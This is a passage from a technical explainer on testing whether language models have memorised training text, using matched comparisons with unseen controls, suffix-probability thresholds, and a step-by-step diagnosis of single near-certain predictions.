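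For a single token, the ratio also depends heavily on how common the token is, because the ratio can't exceed 1 / P(s). If "the" has an average probability of 0.05, its ratio can't go above 20, even in a perfectly memorised passage, while a rare surname's ratio could reach a million through copying. Tiwari and colleagues restrict the method to base models for now, because random prefixes from the original training data may give a biased estimate of P(s) in a tuned model.

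### Comparing with unseen text

A matched comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the text. An auditor uses the same procedure to score the suspected text and a set of controls, which are similar texts that were not in the training data. The model can't have memorised the controls, so their scores show how predictable such text is without memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. If W₁ to W_N are the controls and s is the suspected text, its conformal p-value is

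p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls with score(Wᵢ) ≥ score(s)) / (N + 1)

Suppose an auditor has 19 controls, and the model gives their suffixes probabilities of 0.30, 0.04 and 17 values below 0.04. If the suspected suffix has a probability of 0.20, one control is above it, so its p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. If it has a probability of 0.35, no control is above it, and its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The p-value cannot go below 0.05 with 19 controls, so stronger claims require more controls.

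If the suspected text were another unseen passage of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 passages, so it would come first one time in 20. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the controls are comparable. The probability that the model has not memorised the text also depends on how common memorisation is, so it is not the same as the p-value.

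Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data, on Wikipedia. They took 5,000 passages in the training data from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued with greedy decoding. As mentioned earlier, its output exactly matched the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls. The control rate is the false-positive floor, which is the p-value of an exact match. It is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so an experiment without controls would have considerably overstated the evidence for memorisation.

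With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of members (37) and 0.04% of controls (one). That control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. An exact 50-token match is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than a 10-token match, though far fewer memorised passages produce one.

### Why the threshold depends on length

Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result. Cooper and colleagues also scored each suffix by its probability when the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. They allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so with 5,000 controls a suffix had to score higher than the fifth-highest control. That threshold was 0.95 for ten-token suffixes and 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for 50-token suffixes.

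The thresholds differ because a few of the unseen passages continue with ten very predictable tokens, such as the rest of a long name or a standard phrase. Among 5,000 controls, at least five had a suffix probability of 0.95 or more. Hardly any ordinary passage stays that predictable for 50 tokens, and each uncertain word lowers the suffix probability. The thresholds correspond to a geometric mean probability per token of about 0.995 for the short suffixes and 0.79 for the long ones. A long suffix can therefore be good evidence of memorisation even when most of its tokens are not near-certain.

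To compare the two suffix lengths, Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share of members above the threshold. The difference is 1.06% for ten tokens and 2.64% for 50, so the test detects more memorisation with the longer suffixes even though the model reproduces them less often. In a variant that samples from the whole vocabulary, the 50-token figure is 2.74% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and about 3.7% for both the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

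The threshold for a single token must be at least as high as for ten, because the probability of the first token in a suffix can't be lower than the probability of all ten together. At least five controls must therefore have a first token with a probability of 0.95 or above. A token with a probability of exactly 0.95 could not support a claim of memorisation on this test, and the threshold is probably much closer to 1.

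The results confirm that one-token suffixes reveal little about membership. The model's first choice was correct for 65% of members and 58% of non-members, so a correct guess multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.12. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of non-members passed, only about 0.5% of members did, so even passing would multiply the odds by only about five.

These figures are for arbitrary next tokens in Wikipedia passages. An auditor interested in one kind of token, such as a surname at its first appearance, could use controls of that kind. Unseen surnames are hard to predict, so the threshold might then be much lower.

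### Prompts that can produce any text

A matched comparison also shows when a model's output comes from the prompt rather than from memorisation. Cooper and colleagues told the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 later entries. It repeated the text exactly for 70.1% of the training entries and 70.6% of the later ones.

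Early research on extraction excluded "repeat after me" prompts. A matched comparison doesn't need a special rule for them, because anything that makes members and non-members equally easier to predict also raises the threshold.

The same problem can affect a more serious method, which Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024. They search for a prompt, often a string of nonsense, that makes a model produce a chosen text. If the prompt has fewer tokens than the text, the text counts as memorised. One of their examples was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take".

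Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce this 17-token quotation. They then found a 22-token prompt that made it produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson about being allowed to imagine the worst but having to act afterwards. Brunson said this during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained, so the method wrongly counts the remark as memorised.

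Of the two successful prompts, the Brunson prompt contained several words from the remark, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario", while the Gretzky prompt contained none from the quotation. A rule that penalised shared words might have excluded only the Brunson prompt. Cooper and colleagues also changed the search to accept a prompt when the average probability per token exceeded 0.9, because the original software often accepted prompts that failed to produce the text.

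Schwarzschild and colleagues had run controls with random strings and recent news articles and found no false positives. But they used Pythia models, not the Llama model behind their main results, and the controls did not resemble famous quotations. One counterexample shows that success alone isn't enough to establish memorisation, though not how often the method fails. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line.

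### Memorised books at very low probabilities

To measure how much of a particular book a model has memorised, Cooper and colleagues studied four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books, given the 50 tokens before it. They then rounded the highest score in the later book up to a power of ten and used it as the threshold for memorisation in the earlier one.

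They first had to remove older text that the later books quote. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and one famous line could have pushed the threshold close to 1. The last two columns of the table give the share of each earlier book covered by suffixes above the threshold, and by suffixes at least 100,000 times more probable than the threshold:

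| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Above the threshold | At least 100,000 times above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | not reported |

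A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token suffix corresponds to an average of about 0.38 per token. Unseen prose by the same author never reached that average over so many tokens, so the suffix is strong evidence of memorisation even though few of its tokens need to be near-certain. Being in the training data does not by itself produce high scores, since *Killer Instinct* was in the training data too and only one of its suffixes passed.

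Such passages would almost never appear in the model's output. If the suffix has a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once, which is nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts, sampling would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the matched comparison and that someone could realistically get the model to produce.

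The book thresholds don't come with a false-positive rate, because each is based on a single control book and overlapping suffixes are not independent samples. Another later book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage, which would raise the threshold. For the first three books, though, most of the coverage remains even at a threshold 100,000 times higher, as the last column shows. The thresholds also can't be carried over to another model. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the threshold was 10⁻²⁴ with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 10⁻³⁶ with the 8-billion-parameter version, which is worse at predicting unseen prose.

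### What matching cannot guarantee

The test's accuracy depends on its controls. If they are harder to predict than the suspected text would be for a model that had never seen it, the threshold is too low and the test falsely reports memorisation. The threshold is too high, and the test misses memorised text, if some controls were in the training data without the tester knowing.

The second problem occurred in the Wikipedia experiment, where a manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Ten of these had some of the highest scores. One of them probably set the threshold of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the correct value may be lower still. At the strictest level the controls allowed, removing the 12 raised the calibrated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

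The first problem is harder to detect. Wikipedia entries from 2024 are more likely to describe people and events that are absent from the model's training data. Earlier entries mention many that appear in other training sources, so their suffixes are easier to predict even if the model has not memorised the entry. Some of the gap between members and non-members may therefore come from facts learned from other sources. Matching by topic would reduce this effect but could not remove it, because the controls have to be recent to be unseen, and recent entries have new content.

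Some texts have no close unseen match. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so an auditor would have to use other unseen detective fiction and report the substitution. If a developer hasn't disclosed when the training data ends, a text's date may not show whether the model could have seen it.

The false-positive rate also applies to one text at a time. An auditor who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims. With 5,000 controls, the simplest correction would allow no more than 250 passages if the chance of even one false claim is to stay below 5%. The rate is an average over possible sets of controls, and the true rate varies from set to set. For a threshold based on the fifth-highest of 5,000 scores, it would fall between 0.03% and 0.21% for 95% of sets.

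A text that fails the test may still be memorised. Another prefix might prompt the model to reproduce it, or the model might store it in a form the test doesn't detect. All 5,000 of the earlier Wikipedia passages were in OLMo 2's training data, and fewer than 3% of them passed at the 0.1% level with 50-token suffixes.

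## Diagnosing a single near-certain prediction

Most of the experiments described so far averaged over many prompts. Explaining a single surprising completion usually requires combining several tests. Quick checks should come first, along with checks for faults that would distort later results. For example, comparing a real name with invented ones is pointless if a stray space at the end of the prompt is producing the answer.

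### An order of work

1. Record the probabilities at T = 1, before any truncation, together with the exact tokens of the prompt. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, returns log probabilities from before temperature and penalties by default, but a setting can change this. If the answer spans several tokens, multiply their probabilities. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does this for two-digit numbers. It counts "2" as an answer only if the model stops there, so that "2" does not absorb the probability of "20". Note the model's version too, because providers may replace a model without changing its name, as Joshi and colleagues point out.
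2. Look for the answer elsewhere in the prompt, including system instructions, retrieved documents and worked examples. If it is there, replace every earlier occurrence with another word of the same kind and see whether the prediction changes to match.
3. Shift the prompt's ending. Delete any trailing space or unfinished word. In a chat, try a different prefill or close the reasoning block.
4. Remove the subject, using at least two different placeholders.
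5. Substitute invented names that suggest the same background, ideally 20 or more. This is worth doing for companies and products as well as people, since Saynova and colleagues saw signs of name cues for subjects other than people, which their filters could not check.
6. Paraphrase the question in at least five ways.
7. Put unrelated text in front of the prompt.
8. Give the base model the same tokens up to the measured position.
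9. Lengthen the continuation to about 50 tokens and compare its probability with that of similar unseen text. The continuation should come from a real document that the model may have memorised. The model's own greedy output is no substitute, because greedy decoding picks probable tokens whether or not the model has memorised anything.

Each edit should start from the original prompt and leave everything else unchanged. The remaining tests are worth running even if an early edit removes the certainty, because there may be a second cause.

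### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected results when there is only one cause. "Stays" means that the same token keeps a probability of at least 0.95, and "falls" means that its probability drops below 0.95. An asterisk marks a result that at least one other explanation also predicts.

| Explanation | Replace earlier copies | Shift the ending | Remove the subject | Invented names | Paraphrase | Unrelated text in front | Base model | Longer continuation |
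|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised passage | stays* | stays* | falls* | falls* | falls* | either* | stays* | above unseen text |
| Recalled fact | stays* | stays* | falls* | falls* | stays* | either* | stays* | like unseen text* |
| Name cue | stays* | stays* | falls* | stays* | stays* | either* | stays* | like unseen text* |
| Wording | stays* | stays* | stays* | stays* | falls* | either* | stays* | like unseen text* |
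| Copying | changes to match | stays* | stays* | stays* | stays* | either* | stays* | like unseen text* |
| Cut token | stays* | falls* | stays* | stays* | stays* | either* | stays* | like unseen text* |
| Chat template | stays* | falls* | stays* | stays* | stays* | either* | falls* | like unseen text* |
| Fine-tuned habit | stays* | stays* | stays* | stays* | stays* | either* | falls* | like unseen text* |
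| General predictability | stays* | stays* | stays* | stays* | stays* | either* | stays* | like unseen text* |

A single test will usually leave several explanations open, because only two cells in the table are unmarked. But no two rows are identical, so the full set of results can distinguish between the explanations if there is only one cause.

The entries are tendencies, and some have known exceptions. A strongly memorised passage can survive a changed name or a small rewording, as the altered riddles showed. The last row describes grammar and syntax. In arithmetic, changing the numbers should change the answer, so the useful check is whether the model also gets unfamiliar sums right. To test for copying, the unseen texts in the last column must contain the same kind of repetition as the suspected text, or copying will look like memorisation.

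### A worked example

Suppose a model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.97 as the birthplace of a Swedish painter. Nothing in the prompt mentions the city, and shifting the ending makes no difference. The auditor then removes the name and tries invented Swedish ones. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Prompt | Probability of "Stockholm" | Log odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 0.35 | −0.62 | |
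| Invented Swedish names (average) | 0.93 | 2.59 | +3.21 |
| The painter's name | 0.97 | 3.48 | +0.89 |

A Swedish-looking name adds 3.21 to the log odds of "Stockholm", which raises the odds about 25-fold. The painter's own name adds another 0.89, raising them a further 2.4-fold. The model would have been almost as certain about a stranger with a similar name, so the probability of 0.97 is weak evidence that it has stored this painter's birthplace.

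The 0.89 may not be real, because it depends on how the auditor averages the invented names. Three names with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.81 would average 0.93, but their log odds would average 3.55. That is higher than the painter's 3.48, so the person's contribution would disappear. It is better to report every name's score and the painter's rank among them. If 5 of 19 invented names matched or exceeded the painter's 0.97, the ranking formula for unseen text would give a p-value of 6/20, or 0.30.

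The split also depends on the order of the edits. In the table, the form of the name is added before the person. To reverse the order, the auditor could identify the painter without a name, for instance by describing a famous painting. Suppose "Stockholm" then has a probability of 0.90, or log odds of 2.20. In this order the person adds 2.82 and the name adds 1.28, although the total is still 4.10.

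The two orders give different results because the name and the person's identity carry overlapping information. Both point to Sweden, so whichever comes second adds less. If their effects on the log odds were independent, the order would make no difference. Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, which here assigns 2.24 to the name and 1.85 to the person. This divides the total fairly but hides the overlap, so reporting both orders is more informative. The description also changes the wording of the prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

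Even without a name, the question gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.35, which is already high for one city. If a differently worded question without a name gave it only 0.001, the original wording would account for a further 6.3 in log odds, more than the name and the person combined.

### Does a memorised suffix survive other text?

Putting unrelated text in front of a prompt seems like a good test of memorisation, since one might expect a model to continue a stored passage whatever came before it. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B. For 50,000 passages drawn at random from the web-text part of the Pile, they measured the probability of a 32-token suffix after prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens.

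They scored each suffix after the prefix alone, after the prefix with a related document in front of it, and after the prefix with an unrelated document in front of it. They chose the documents with a search model, taking the nearest and farthest matches among 67,655 texts from Wikipedia, PubMed and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A suffix counted as extractable if its log probability was above −16, which is a probability of about one in nine million, or a geometric mean of 0.61 per token. Many of these suffixes were therefore far from near-certain.

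The sizes and overlaps of the groups they report show how many extractable suffixes remained so when an unrelated document came first:

| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93 of 116 (80%) | 364 of 384 (95%) | 639 of 659 (97%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65 of 87 (75%) | 299 of 325 (92%) | 554 of 582 (95%) |
| Falcon 7B | 37 of 44 (84%) | 265 of 285 (93%) | 555 of 571 (97%) |

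Longer prefixes made the result much more stable. Other suffixes became extractable only when the unrelated document was present. Across the three models, with 32-token prefixes, 52 suffixes stopped being extractable when the unrelated document was added and 35 became extractable. With 128-token prefixes, 64 stopped being extractable and 65 became extractable. With related documents and 128-token prefixes, the counts were 62 and 81. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context mostly suppresses extraction, but their figures support this only for short prefixes.

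Most label changes involved suffixes already close to the threshold, where a small shift in probability is enough to change the label, but some shifts were much larger. Llama gave one suffix, a standard paragraph from a Yellow Pages website, a probability of 0.057 after its prefix alone, or a geometric mean of 0.91 per token. When a question about statistical plots came before the prefix, the mean fell to 0.21 per token and the suffix became practically impossible to extract.

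If adding other text to the prompt removes the prediction, the model may still have memorised the passage. The weights are the same in both runs, and taking the added text away restores the prediction. The failure shows only that this prefix doesn't produce the suffix in every setting. Added text can also make a memorised continuation more likely. Llama had very probably memorised Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", but it gave the poem's continuation a probability of only about one in 1.7 billion after a 32-token prefix alone. The probability rose to about one in 6,700 when the prompt also contained other text, including a question about words for people who love silence.

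A prediction that survives isn't necessarily memorised either. The published examples include a forum post that repeats its own sentences and a PDF file that numbers its parts in order, which a model could continue by copying or counting. The study has no comparison with unseen text, so it can't show how many of the extractable suffixes were memorised. All three models were trained on web text of this kind, but they may not all have seen every passage.

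A fall in probability may even be a sign of memorisation. In *ReCaLL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed unseen passages in front of a text and divided its new log probability by the original one. The probability of text from the training data ("members") tended to fall more than that of other text. On one set of Wikipedia passages, the ratio separated members from non-members with an AUC of about 90%, where AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member and guessing gives 50%. But the members were older than the non-members, and the method may have picked up the difference in age. On a set with better-matched groups, the average AUC was only 53% to 57%, so a fall is weak evidence of memorisation at best.

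Whether a model recalls a memorised passage can depend on where the prefix starts. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with excerpts from old books. Given the first 50 tokens of a training sequence it had seen 128 times, their 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly in 248 of 500 cases. Recall dropped sharply when the prefix started a little later, and longer prefixes only partly made up for this. An outsider rarely knows where the training sequences began, so it's worth trying several starting points before concluding that a model hasn't memorised a passage.

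These results suggest that an auditor should use several unrelated texts, report the change in log probability instead of a yes-or-no label, and put the same texts before comparable unseen passages. The auditor also has to keep the chat template fixed. When Satvaty and colleagues placed the prefix inside a template, measured memorisation fell by far more than with any added document, because the suffix no longer followed the prefix directly.

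### When the interface hides the numbers

These tests are easiest on an open-weight model, where one can compute the probability of any token. Commercial interfaces provide fewer probabilities, and access has been shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini provided log probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never provided them. Some interfaces that still provide them now list fewer tokens. OpenAI's API includes the option, but according to its *Create chat completion* reference, support for settings varies between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

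A short list of the most likely tokens is usually enough for the original prediction. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) collected yes-or-no verdicts from three models on mathematics problems, and 68% to 96% of the probabilities for "yes" were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Limiting the list to the top 20 tokens changed the accuracy of the resulting scores by less than 0.0001.

The limit matters more after an edit, when the answer may drop off the list. Even then, the list gives an upper bound on the answer's probability. If the least likely of the 20 listed tokens has a probability of 0.002, a missing "Stockholm" has at most that probability, so its log odds have fallen from 3.48 to −6.2 or less. When the answer has several valid forms, one should also report how much probability the listed forms cover. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* treats any result with coverage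 below 0.90 as unreliable.

If token probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling can estimate them. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimated the probability of each word in a text from 100 samples on open models and 10 on commercial ones. Ten identical answers give 95% confidence only that the answer's probability is at least 0.74, while 100 raise that bound to 0.97. The study also gave partial credit for words with similar meanings, which makes the estimate for a whole passage more stable. But partial credit would blur the difference between "Stockholm" and "Gothenburg", so exact matches are better for diagnosing one answer.

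Even with so few samples, the method identified an average of 42% of members across three commercial models at a false-positive rate of 5%. It needs separate samples for each word in each of three contexts, or about 960 requests for a 32-word text.

Scoring a long continuation is harder, because an interface may give log probabilities for tokens the model generates but not for text the auditor supplies. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) faced this limit with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so it instead asked them whether a proposed answer was supported and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". That measures the model's judgement of an answer, which may differ from the probability of producing it. If the interface accepts a prefill, the auditor can instead supply the true text one token at a time and read each next token's log probability from the list.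 A 50-token suffix then takes 50 requests, and the method gives only a bound wherever the true token is missing from the list.

If the developer has not released the base model, it is hard to tell a fine-tuned habit from general predictability. Testing models from other developers helps a little. If they are all near-certain of the same token, the prediction is less likely to be a habit peculiar to one company's fine-tuning. They may still share training data, so agreement doesn't rule out memorisation. If the training data is also secret, the auditor has to choose unseen text by publication date and can't count how often the suspected passage appeared in it.

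### Edits that change the question

An edit to the prompt is informative only if, apart from the cause being tested, it leaves the original answer just as appropriate. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked DeepSeek-Chat to pick a Shakespeare play, its answer had an average probability of 0.979. When they asked for a play "uniformly at random", the average was 0.4. The second prompt asks for something different and should produce a less certain answer, so the drop is not evidence of sensitivity to wording. A paraphrase test should use only rewordings that a person would answer in the same way.

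Invented names raise a similar problem in tuned models. A model may respond that it has no information about the person, which lowers the probability of "Stockholm" even if the name still suggests that city. The auditor can reduce this by prefilling the start of the answer, or by reporting both the total probability of all place names and Stockholm's share of it.

When a prediction has several causes, testing them one at a time can miss them all. Suppose a model has memorised the painter's birthplace and the prompt also mentions Stockholm earlier. If we remove the painter's name, the probability of "Stockholm" may stay at 0.97 because the model can copy the word from the prompt. If we replace the earlier "Stockholm" instead, the probability may also stay at 0.97 because the model can recall the fact. Only making both edits together would lower the probability and show that either cause was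 enough on its own.

Testing the edits in combination solves this problem. Four possible causes require 16 prompts, including the original, which is manageable for one prediction. If removing any one of several causes leaves the token near-certain but removing all of them does not, the auditor should report them as joint explanations instead of choosing the one with the largest individual effect.
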